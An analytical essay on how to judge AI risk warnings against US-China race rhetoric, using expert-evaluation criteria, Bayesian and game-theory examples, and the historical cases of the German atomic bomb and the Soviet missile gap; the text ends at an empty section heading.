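# How to distinguish serious warnings about AI risk from race rhetoric that could become self-fulfilling

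## What is being judged, and by which tests

Public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) fall into two broad kinds. A risk warning is a claim that AI could do grave harm whoever builds it, for example because people lose control of a very capable system or use one to design a weapon. A race claim is a claim that a rival is competing to build AI that would give it a decisive advantage, and that one's own side must build it first. In American debate the rival is nearly always China. Both kinds tend to concern AI more capable than most people have used. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, and a few researchers think it already exists. Superintelligence would far surpass any human in nearly every field.

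Race claims now come from the top of US politics and business. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects several. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended that the US race to AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of the need to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". President Donald Trump has proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

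A mistaken risk warning can waste money and delay useful products. If a race claim is mistaken, it can help start the race it describes, because the rival hears it too and has to decide what to do.

### Five claims in one alarm

Many alarms about AI combine serious warnings with race rhetoric. A typical argument, in composite form, is: superintelligence could be catastrophic, China is months from building it, and a world under Beijing's control would be intolerable, so the United States must go faster. Evidence for one of these claims is seldom evidence for another.

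1. The technology is dangerous. The evidence lies in AI systems themselves: tests, incidents, and arguments about how more capable systems would behave.
2. The rival wants it. The evidence lies in the rival's budgets, orders and plans.
3. The rival is close. Chips, skilled staff and the measured performance of the rival's models bear on this.
4. Losing would be disastrous. This depends on whether coming first confers lasting power, and on what the winner would do with it.
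5. The proposed remedy would help. Here the question is what the remedy would cause, including the rival's response to it.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) similarly reconstruct the case for racing from four assumptions. The first is that AGI is feasible soon. The second is that whoever controls it while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals for good. The third is that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who holds that advantage. The fourth is that some other actor is already racing, or probably will. On this reading, losing would be disastrous only if the winner gained lasting dominance and would abuse it, and either condition could be false even if the other were true.

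Much of their paper grants all four assumptions and still argues against racing. They say haste raises the chance that humans lose control of AGI, that someone misuses it, or that a state which fears falling behind starts a preventive war. Advocates of speed reply that research on keeping AI under control may depend on having more capable models to study and to use as researchers, in which case slowing down would slow safety work too. This dispute concerns only the remedy, which a speaker who has proved the other four claims has not yet addressed.

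The same event can support opposite remedies. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in early 2025, US technology shares plunged and people spoke of a "Sputnik moment". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites later analysis suggesting that simply extending existing trends would have predicted the model's performance. Several analysts took the episode as a reason for stricter export controls, the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China, rather than for the United States to speed up. The same paper cites evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress in the past, which bears on how close China is to catching up but not on what it wants.

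People also combine the claims in different ways. A piece on the website of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, called Chinese dominance in AI the technology's greatest risk, which is a race claim with hardly any risk warning. Rendall and colleagues, by contrast, think superintelligence could endanger human survival but write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

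The argument for racing works only if the last four claims on the list are all true. If each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. These figures are only illustrative, and a 41% chance of disaster could well justify doing something. But a listener who finds each claim likely may become more confident in the conclusion than the odds warrant, and a remedy chosen on such odds should not do great harm in the other 59% of cases.

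### Threat inflation

Political scientists studied exaggerated alarms long before AI became a political subject. In *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, a collection of essays centred on the Iraq war, Thrall and Cramer (2009) define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern that "goes beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". They add that many scholars, including some of the book's contributors, find the definition imperfect.

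In *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, Rosenberg (2025) distinguishes knowing exaggeration from honest alarm, or "threat emphasis", but concedes that the two are hard to tell apart without knowing the speaker's intentions. For an outsider, it is more practical to group honest exaggeration with the knowing kind, because both can then be judged by the evidence for the threat rather than by what the speaker privately believed.

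Realist scholars, who explain state behaviour by the search for security in an uncertain world, argue that nobody can usually tell at the time which estimates of a threat are exaggerated. Thrall and Cramer illustrate this view with Iraq, asking how a leader could have known for sure, even with inspections, that no weapons remained hidden. This is a fair objection to judging warnings by hindsight, since a threat that later proved small does not by itself show that the person who warned of it was at fault. But readers can still ask what evidence the speaker had at the time and how much certainty the speaker claimed from it.

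There are good reasons to expect some exaggeration of threats. A study from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, lists several: politicians fear sounding weak, agencies want to protect their budgets and avoid blame if disaster strikes, and frightening news sells. Rosenberg observes that politicians often face worse consequences for understating a threat than for overstating it, and that few people have a strong incentive to talk a threat down. A psychological bias can also distort the claim about what the rival wants. People tend to attribute others' hostile-looking acts to character and their own to circumstance, so each side can see the other's arms purchases as aggression and its own as defence. The Cato Institute study also acknowledges that governments sometimes underestimate threats, with grave consequences, as Europeans did with Hitler. Incentives to exaggerate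 are a reason to check a claim, which may still turn out to be true.

The definition assumes a disinterested analyst. Such analysts are scarce in AI because many of the people who best understand the most capable systems work for the companies that sell them, so outsiders have to rely on substitutes.

### Tests for a layperson

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other when the novice cannot judge the disputed matter directly. He listed five sources of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who assess experts (including degrees and other credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

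None of these tests is simple to apply. Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which a novice cannot judge to be true or false. A novice can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other never does. That is some evidence that the first expert knows more, though Goldman warns that a polished debater can fake it. Agreement among experts counts only to the extent that they reached their views independently. A guru with a thousand obedient followers counts as one opinion, and Goldman would not trust creationists over evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists.

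Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best source of evidence, because claims that only specialists can assess at first can later become ones anyone can check. For example, only a specialist can say now whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but anyone there will be able to tell on the day. A track record is stronger evidence when lucky guesses are unlikely, as with the question of which series of steps will land a spacecraft on the Moon. By that standard, correctly forecasting that AI will keep improving deserves little credit, far less than correctly forecasting that it will reach a measurable level of ability by a given date.

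Adapted to warnings about AI, Goldman's list yields five tests:

- **Track record.** How did the speaker's earlier dated, checkable predictions turn out?
- **Disclosed assumptions.** Has the speaker published the premises, data and probabilities behind the claim, so that others can test them?
- **Independent corroboration.** Do people agree who have their own evidence and do not gain from the claim?
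- **The speaker's interests.** Who benefits if the public believes it?
- **The argument itself.** Does the conclusion follow, and has the speaker answered the best objections?

The test of disclosed assumptions comes from Goldman's first source, since nobody can assess an argument whose premises are hidden. Credentials count as corroboration because Goldman treats them as a kind of agreement, in which established experts certify people who have mastered what those experts believe. Interests can also count in a speaker's favour, through a costly signal. This is a statement or act that a speaker would be unlikely to make unless sincere, because they lose something by it, such as a company's decision to give up sales over a danger it has announced. All five tests apply equally to people who dismiss warnings. For example, an investor who calls the danger imaginary has an interest, and a sceptic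 who predicted that progress would stall has a track record.

Levy (2024), in the *Erkenntnis* article *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects that novices cannot apply such tests without the expertise they lack. Levy goes through Goldman's sources in turn. Well-prepared debaters outshine real experts unless the experts are also skilled debaters. Scientists constantly rely on one another, so judging whether they agree for good reasons or out of conformity requires detailed knowledge of their field. Consulting people who rate experts doesn't solve the problem, because the novice must then decide which raters to trust. Interests are also hard to assess. Climate sceptics take industry money, but they reply that climate scientists depend on grants. Even track records become contested, as with economists and epidemiologists, who still disagree about what the Covid lockdowns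 achieved.

Levy compares a novice who judges such matters to an expert who passes judgement in someone else's field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing and regard as unreliable. On this view, the tests let people extend their existing trust in a journal or university to a new claim that it endorses. Someone who starts out trusting the wrong institutions will end up more mistaken, even if they apply the tests as carefully as anyone else.

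Levy still thinks Goldman's criteria are the right ones, accepts that people gain knowledge by using them, and grants that a reminder to check someone's funding or standing can help. But Levy denies that the criteria can help a person who has no idea whom to trust. Levy also allows that some track records are plain enough for anyone to read, but argues that disputes of that sort do not last, writing that "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now". This argument fits climate science, which people have debated for decades, better than it fits AI, where many forecasts with specific dates are only a year or two old and have only begun to come due.

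The objection also applies more strongly to some of the five component claims than to others. It is strongest when a layperson tries to judge whether superintelligence would escape control. It is weaker on whether a rival is close, because outsiders can examine chip counts and released models, although these would not reveal a secret programme. Some checks take almost no expertise, such as whether a forecast carried a date, whether its author published the assumptions, and whether two reports rest on the same anonymous official. These checks can justify more or less confidence in a claim, but they rarely settle it.

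### What a speaker's motive shows

An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out, as Goldman notes. Critics of AI warnings often look no further and charge that the warnings are marketing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a rush to superintelligence would probably kill everybody, reply on the book's website in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*. They say that whether executives profit from talk of danger is slight evidence about how far to trust executives, but no evidence about how a machine smarter than people would behave.

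As further evidence, they note that researchers with no corporate stake, including themselves, warned against racing to build such machines years before today's AI companies existed, and that company leaders often play the danger down. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When he testified before Congress in 2023, he left out that threat and listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity.

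The reply is right that a motive to say something does not make it false. The early warnings are also some evidence that such warnings are not just company promotion, since a person cannot promote a company that does not exist, though researchers and authors have reputations to build and books to sell. But the reply's advice is to set the speakers aside and weigh the arguments, which is the hardest of the five tests for a layperson. Anyone who cannot follow the argument must rely partly on testimony, and the speaker's motive should affect how much weight they give that testimony.

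The same reasoning applies to race claims. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the charge that the story of a US-China race for dominance began as "a fiction", and that many of its prominent promoters stand to gain through investments and favourable regulation. Even if the charge is right about their motives, China could still have a crash programme. The passage also asserts that the stronger versions of the race story do not fit how China itself frames and develops AI. That assertion does bear on whether the race claims are true, but it needs evidence about China.

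A source's interest in a conclusion should affect how much weight its claims get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove any particular favourable report wrong, but readers learn less from one funded by a company, because it was likely to be favourable anyway.

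Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a crash programme to build AGI. An official whose budget would grow if people believed in the programme then announces that it exists. The official would make this announcement 90% of the time if the programme were real and 60% of the time if it were not. In 100 such situations, the programme would exist in 20, and the official would announce it in 18 of them. In the other 80 there would be no programme, but the official would still announce one in 48. Of the 66 announcements, 18 would be true, so the outsider's estimate should rise from 20% to about 27%.

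An official with no stake might raise a false alarm only 10% of the time when there is no programme. There would then be 18 true announcements and 8 false ones, and the estimate should rise to about 69%. Both officials are equally likely to speak up when the programme is real, so the estimates differ only because the official with a stake is more likely to raise a false alarm.

| Speaker | Announces if the programme is real | Announces if it is not | Estimate after an announcement | Estimate after silence |
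|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interested | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| No stake | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |

When an official has a strong interest in making the announcement, silence is stronger evidence than the announcement. The announcement raises the estimate from 20% to about 27%, while silence lowers it to about 6%. Statements against a speaker's interest deserve attention for the same reason, since the speaker had a motive not to make them.

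Now a second official repeats the announcement. If this official would repeat it whether or not it was true, the estimate stays at 27%. Goldman proves the general case with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence. The revision depends on how likely the second person is to agree with the first when the claim is true, compared with when it is false. If the two probabilities are equal, they cancel out, even if both are low. Someone who echoes the first speaker only 40% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, still adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

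If the second official had had separate evidence and the same habits as the first, the estimate would have risen to 36%. An official who started from the first report but checked it, and who would repeat it 90% of the time if it were true and 45% if it were false, would have brought the estimate to about 43%. Ten newspapers that quote one briefing add no evidence beyond the briefing itself, and a single careful check can add more than all ten. In practice nobody knows these percentages, and the exercise mainly shows that the question to ask about a speaker is whether they would have said the same thing if the claim were false.

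### Claims that come true because people act on them

Unlike many factual claims, such as predictions about the orbit of Halley's comet, race claims can alter what they describe. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) gives the classic account of how this happens. It starts from a theorem of the sociologist W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Merton then imagines a sound bank in 1932 that is rumoured to be insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms more depositors, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once.

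A self-fulfilling claim is one that is false or doubtful when made and becomes true because people act on it. Merton observed that this produces a "reign of error", because the prophet can cite events as proof of having been right all along. In one of his examples, which is close to the present subject, two nations come to believe that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to bring it on. Scholars of international relations call this pattern a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel threatened and respond in kind. Rosenberg notes that talk, like weapons, can worsen the dilemma, partly by shaping how each side reads the other's moves.

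A simple game shows how words alone could start an AI race. Countries A and B each choose whether to restrain their AI programme or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries do best if both restrain, but restraint is risky because a country that restrains alone gets nothing. Let p be the probability A assigns to B restraining. A's expected payoff is 4p if it restrains and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, if it races. Restraint is therefore the better choice only when 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means p must be above two-thirds.

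Suppose A begins with p at 80%. Restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so A restrains. Then a warning that B is racing, true or false, lowers p to 60%. Restraint is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so A races. If B hears the same warning and expects A to react to it, B makes the same calculation and also races. Each gets 2 instead of 4, and each sees the other racing, so the warning seems to have been correct. If the warning had lowered p only to 70%, A would still have restrained, because restraint would be worth 2.8 and racing 2.7. The damage a false alarm does therefore depends on how close its listeners already are to the threshold.

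Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* shows why ignoring speakers who are known to want a race may not be enough. In its model, two countries choose between hawkish and dovish actions, and neither is sure of the other's disposition. A third party can only talk, and everybody knows that this third party is a hawk who wants country A to act aggressively. The hawk knows A's disposition and speaks up when A's leader is a moderate who would stay peaceful unless frightened. B hears the message, expects trouble from A and prepares for it. A foresees this and turns hawkish too. Both countries would be better off without the hawk, yet neither gains by being the only one to disregard the message. This is a theorem about a model, not an observation of governments, but it suggests that a listener who has rightly discounted a biased speaker still has to consider how the rival will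 take the same speech.

All of this depends on the payoffs. If the payoff from racing alone were 5 instead of 3, racing would be worth 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p at every possible value of p. Both countries would then race whatever they believed about each other, and no speech would make any difference. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Its only equilibrium, an outcome from which neither side gains by departing alone, is for both to race. The original game has two equilibria, one in which both show restraint and one in which both race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls such a game a trust dilemma.

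Writers on AI disagree about which game-theory model fits the competition between countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the prisoner's dilemma model, which they attribute to advocates of racing. In that model, each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that countries face a trust dilemma. On its account, if superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for, a race also brings the highest risks of war and of losing control of the technology, so both states would do better to cooperate.

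The disagreement is over the value of racing while the other side holds back, which depends largely on the first of the five component claims. A government that believes it could lose control of a hastily built AI will prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. One that sees AI as an ordinary weapon, powerful but controllable, may well prefer to race alone. A risk warning that both sides believe can therefore make restraint possible, while a race claim can undo it. The usual alarm combines the two, so it pushes governments both toward restraint and away from it.

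The consequences of being wrong help explain why people act on race claims before they have the evidence. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, notes that a depositor who withdraws savings from a sound bank loses little, while one who leaves them in a failing bank loses everything, so it is rational to withdraw on a rumour. A government may likewise reason that needless haste would cost only money, while coming second could end its independence. The comparison fails if haste is itself dangerous. In several formal models, including one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, competitors give up some safety for speed. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* warns that false belief in an arms race could push the leaders of a government AGI project into taking risks that make catastrophe more likely, and recommends that such a project spend heavily on finding out how far China has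 really got.

The charge that a claim is self-fulfilling needs proof as well. By Biggs's definition, it holds only if a different belief would have led to a different outcome. For AI, the accuser has to show that the rival would have held back if nobody had claimed there was a race. A rival who was already racing, or who faced the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, does not meet this definition. Merton's own example, the bank run, is a reason for accusers to be careful. Economic historians have studied American banks of the 1930s, including those in the Chicago panic of 1932. Biggs reports that the banks that failed already differed in fundamental ways from those that survived, and that there is little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. Runs did force some sound banks to suspend withdrawals for a time, so the mechanism exists, but it ruined fewer banks than Merton's example suggests.

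Prophecies can also defeat themselves. In a footnote, Merton describes the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so much that the predicted event never happens. If a warning about a dangerous AI system leads its developer to add safeguards and no harm follows, the warning will look false afterwards. Judging speakers by their track record can therefore credit someone with foresight when their race claim helped to cause the race, and blame someone for a false alarm when their warning prevented an accident. But anyone whose prediction failed can say that their warning prevented the harm, so this defence should count only where there is evidence that somebody heeded the warning and that what they did could plausibly have prevented the harm. The defence is easier to assess if the speaker said beforehand what would happen if nobody acted, and easier still if there is a place where nobody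 did, because the prediction can be checked there.

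## The German bomb and the missile gap, two race warnings whose truth is now known

In 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make a new kind of bomb and hinted that Germany was interested in it. After 1957 American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. Archives now show that Germany gave up on a wartime bomb in 1942, and that in mid-1961 the Soviet Union had four launchers for missiles that could reach America. A year earlier, US agencies had forecast that it would have between 50 and 200 by then. We can therefore compare each warning with what someone could have found out at the time.

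### What Szilard and Einstein knew

*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) offers the German bomb and the missile gap as a caution to AI researchers. According to the essay, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. After chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in the winter of 1938–39, Szilard and Enrico Fermi began experiments in America that suggested a chain reaction would work. Szilard turned to Einstein, whose name would get a president's attention.

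Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, was careful not to overstate his certainty. He thought it almost certain that physicists could soon set up a chain reaction. He called it "conceivable – though much less certain" that this would lead to extremely powerful bombs, which might be too heavy for an aircraft. He gave just two facts about Germany. It had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American experiments on uranium. He asked for someone to keep the government in touch with the physicists, a secure supply of ore, and money to speed up work in university laboratories, but not for a crash programme.

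The letter does well on disclosed assumptions, since American diplomats and physicists could have checked most of it. The result on interests is mixed. Szilard stood to gain, because the letter sought money for research like his own. But he had kept quiet for six years about an idea that would have brought him credit. Giving up that credit is evidence that he feared what the idea could do.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat, a Pole working in Liverpool, also worried about a German bomb and raised the matter with his superior, James Chadwick, in November 1939. Their experiments contributed to a 1941 British report that helped persuade the Americans, according to the Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat*. The experiments were independent evidence that a bomb was feasible, but they didn't show what Germany was doing, and the British physicists knew little more about that than Szilard did.

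They did have reasons for concern. Germans had discovered fission, and Germany had leading physicists such as Werner Heisenberg. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, many believed that Germany might be two years ahead. The historian Mark Walker judges that the two countries' projects were comparable until the summer of 1942. So the race claim was reasonable when Einstein made it, and it was roughly true for about three years.

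By late 1941 the German invasion of the Soviet Union had stalled, and the army reviewed its research for anything that could still affect the war. It concluded that the uranium project could not and handed it to a civilian agency, as Walker explains in a summary for the Deutsches Museum in Munich. In June 1942 Heisenberg told a military delegation that he was sceptical about a bomb, and Germany dropped the idea, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. Work on reactors continued on a small scale.

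Heisenberg kept that work going partly with a race claim of his own, that Germany had to continue because the Americans were probably working on the problem. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, gave the research strong support. The scientists had an obvious interest in continuing, since losing the project could have meant being sent to the front. Heisenberg did not know what the Americans were doing, but he was right about them, so anyone who dismissed his claim as self-interested would have been wrong.

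### How the warning outlived its evidence

American fear of a German bomb peaked around the time Germany gave up on building one. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no access to intelligence on Germany and assumed that the Germans were as clever and as well informed as his own side. He was right about that, but German physicists judged the task harder and riskier, and Germany made a different choice. Wellerstein thinks Compton's fear was genuine but also self-serving, because it supported the faster American programme he wanted.

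By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. It could easily follow Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of the huge industrial plant a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that a German weapon was unlikely. But while any real possibility remained, he wrote, "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". He wanted the British to explain away both the early interest of German scientists and every report that Germany had enough raw material.

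This standard is hard to meet because Germany's scientists had been interested early on, and no later discovery could change that. Groves had a reasonable argument, since failing to see a bomb project is different from knowing there is none, and a mistake could have led to the destruction of London. But the same reasoning would have justified continuing almost regardless of what the spies reported.

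Other senior officials were already changing their language. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few members of Congress in February 1944 that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". In June he told some of the same people that America *had been* in a serious race. By then, Wellerstein notes, the German threat served to justify what the project had already done.

The best evidence came from Alsos, a mission of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies into Europe. They seized papers and laboratories, questioned scientists and tested river water for radioactivity. In November 1944 they reached the university at Strasbourg, where the Nazis had placed leading scientists. The captured Germans would not talk, but Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, found many of their papers, according to HistoryNet. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb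 and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Even he wanted more confirmation, and Groves seems not to have accepted the conclusion until the Allies had captured the remaining people and material in the spring of 1945.

Rotblat had moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In November 1944 Chadwick told him that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave because, in his words, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". He was the only scientist to leave the laboratory on moral grounds. The security service had wrongly suspected him of spying, and its chief at Los Alamos insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving.

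In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, Rotblat described why others stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let someone else decide how their work was used. He also recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

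So a sincere and well-founded race claim did persist after the evidence stopped supporting it. But better information about Germany would probably not have stopped the project that the claim had started, because by 1944 the project had other purposes. Rotblat had joined to deter a German bomb, so he knew what finding would make him leave. The project as a whole had no such stopping rule. Anyone who hears a call to race can ask for one at the start, before jobs and budgets depend on the work continuing.

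The warning about a German bomb was not strictly self-fulfilling, because Germany never raced. The arms race that followed was with the Soviet Union, which Einstein's letter did not mention. Walker argues in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* that without credible reports of a German project, there would have been no American bomb in the summer of 1945 and no nuclear arms race immediately afterwards. Belfield suggests that the alarm may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, though nobody can test that. He still thinks the scientists were arguably right to act as they did on what they knew early in the war. That seems right, though later decisions were less justified.

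### The missile gap in numbers

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. American planners feared that Soviet missiles could soon destroy US bombers on the ground, leaving the country unable to strike back.

US intelligence agencies wrote joint forecasts called National Intelligence Estimates, in which any agency could dissent in a footnote. In December 1957 they said that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready for use sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. A talking paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) calls this the greatest overestimate of the period. From February 1960 the agencies counted launchers, which are a better measure of how many missiles a country can fire at once.

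| Estimate | Mid-1961: main figure | Air Force | Army and Navy | Mid-1963: main figure | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 140 | 350–450 | 640 | – |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | – | 75–125 | about 250 | – |
| Later count | 4 | | | 91 | | |

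The main figure for August 1960 is the one the CIA's director preferred. The forecasts made that summer for mid-1961 appear in *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The count of 10–25 launchers is for September 1961 rather than mid-year, and comes from *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an in-house CIA history.

The Air Force's forecast of August 1960 was 50 times the actual number of launchers, which turned out to be four. The CIA's forecast was nearly 40 times the actual number, and the Army and Navy's, which was the closest, was still more than 12 times.

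The US agencies all misread one Soviet decision. The first Soviet ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, weighed about 500,000 pounds and ran on fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. It launched satellites well but was a clumsy weapon. American analysts later concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders chose to deploy very few SS-6s and wait for a smaller successor. The agencies saw the SS-6 tests continue and assumed that large numbers would follow.

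### The gap in politics

Parts of the secret estimates leaked, and politicians compared the missiles the Soviet Union might have with those the United States planned to have. In 1959 the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviets could soon have a three-to-one advantage. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, because the agencies now judged what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing that month by promising to find out why the "yardstick" had changed. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, answered that the agency now had better evidence, and faced hours of sceptical questions.

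Suspicion was reasonable, since a government that lowers its estimate of a threat in an election year also has a motive. Senators had motives too. Parkinson and Potter record that Air Force generals who publicly disputed President Eisenhower's defence policy often had the support of Johnson, Stuart Symington, Henry Jackson and John Kennedy. Johnson, Symington and Kennedy all sought the Democratic nomination for president in 1960, and Kennedy won it and campaigned on the missile gap.

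It is unclear how far Kennedy believed in the missile gap. Military Wiki, a weak source because it is written by volunteers, reports that Dulles briefed Kennedy and Johnson in July 1960 on how widely the agencies' estimates differed. If so, Kennedy knew during the campaign that the agencies disagreed, although even their lowest estimate would have been alarming.

The dispute also disrupted the search for evidence that could settle it. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 spy plane sent to photograph several suspected missile sites, and flights over the Soviet Union stopped. Parkinson and Potter trace the flight directly to the missile controversy and think it would have identified launch facilities at two of the sites. In August a Corona satellite returned its first film, which held more usable photography of the country than all 24 U-2 flights together. Early satellite pictures were coarse,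 but as coverage grew through 1961, one suspected site after another turned out to be empty or barely begun.

Meanwhile Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported in May 1961 that the gap was a hoax. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted the world to believe in a huge missile force that hardly existed. Penkovskiy added that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, because it could direct its whole economy to building them. By September the agencies had cut their estimate to 10–25 Soviet launchers. The United States had about 40 ICBMs in service, according to the analyst Daniel Ellsberg, whom Belfield quotes, and the gap favoured America by ten to one.

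### What someone could have checked in 1960

Voters could check very little because the estimates and photographs were classified. But they could know that a similar warning had already proved wrong. In the mid-1950s, US agencies had forecast hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers; the Soviets had 30 of the main type in 1956 and, by Belfield's account, built only 93 in all. Voters could also notice that the loudest warnings came from the Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles.

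A senator with access to the estimates could have learned much more. In the August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the agencies were fairly candid about their assumptions. They could not positively identify any operational launch site outside the test range. Direct evidence was too thin, so they relied partly on Soviet strategic ideas, production habits and a sense of the programme's pace, which made the launcher figures largely deductions about what the Soviets ought to want.

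The Air Force relied even more on this kind of reasoning for its higher figures. Its intelligence chief believed that Soviet leaders would not be content with deterring an attack and must be seeking decisive superiority. In the February 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, he calculated the force they would need for that goal and forecast that they would build it. He inferred how close the Soviets were to superiority from his belief that they wanted it, without separate evidence for either.

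By August 1959, earlier forecasts could also be checked. A panel of outside experts had met in November 1958, when the Soviets had carried out ten ICBM tests, and expected 20 to 30 more by the following July. By August there had been 15. The panel concluded that the programme was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort, and the agencies agreed. The forecasters had used their track record, revising their view after a dated prediction failed. They did not revise it enough, partly because they meant to adjust their estimates gradually, according to the CIA paper.

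Three agencies expected a large force, but their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed because they shared their evidence and consulted many of the same specialists. However, the Air Force was slow to share its list of suspected sites. When a joint group finally examined about 95 locations in spring 1960, it confirmed only the test range that was already known.

Some of the evidence for the missile gap came from Khrushchev. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and that June a CIA paper accepted this as fact. Khrushchev gained from being believed and would have said much the same without the missiles, so his claim should hardly have changed the estimate.

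The agencies disagreed mainly about what it meant that they had found no missile sites. Most held that missiles could be in the large areas of the Soviet Union that remained unphotographed. The Army's intelligence chief objected that the lack of signs was itself evidence, and that rejecting it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". Within the CIA, Roland Inlow worked out that a substantial programme might need up to 500,000 construction workers, which should have left traces even where no plane had flown.

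How much an analyst should lower an estimate after finding no missiles depends on how easily missiles can be hidden, as some invented figures show. Suppose the analyst thinks a large deployment is 70% likely, and would expect to find no signs 95% of the time if there were none. If a large deployment would escape notice 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the estimate only to about 66%. If it would escape notice 40% of the time, the estimate falls to about 50%, and if only 10% of the time, to about 20%. The Air Force was in effect assuming that missiles were easy to hide, and Inlow's calculations suggested that they were not. Satellites ended the argument by making missiles much harder to miss.

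Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, drafted a briefing note in February 1961 that described the evidence on missile numbers as "fragmentary and equivocal". The agencies would rather have given no figures, but the threat was too important to pass over and defence planners needed numbers. Once the figures existed, people could quote them without mentioning the doubts.

### Why the errors ran upward

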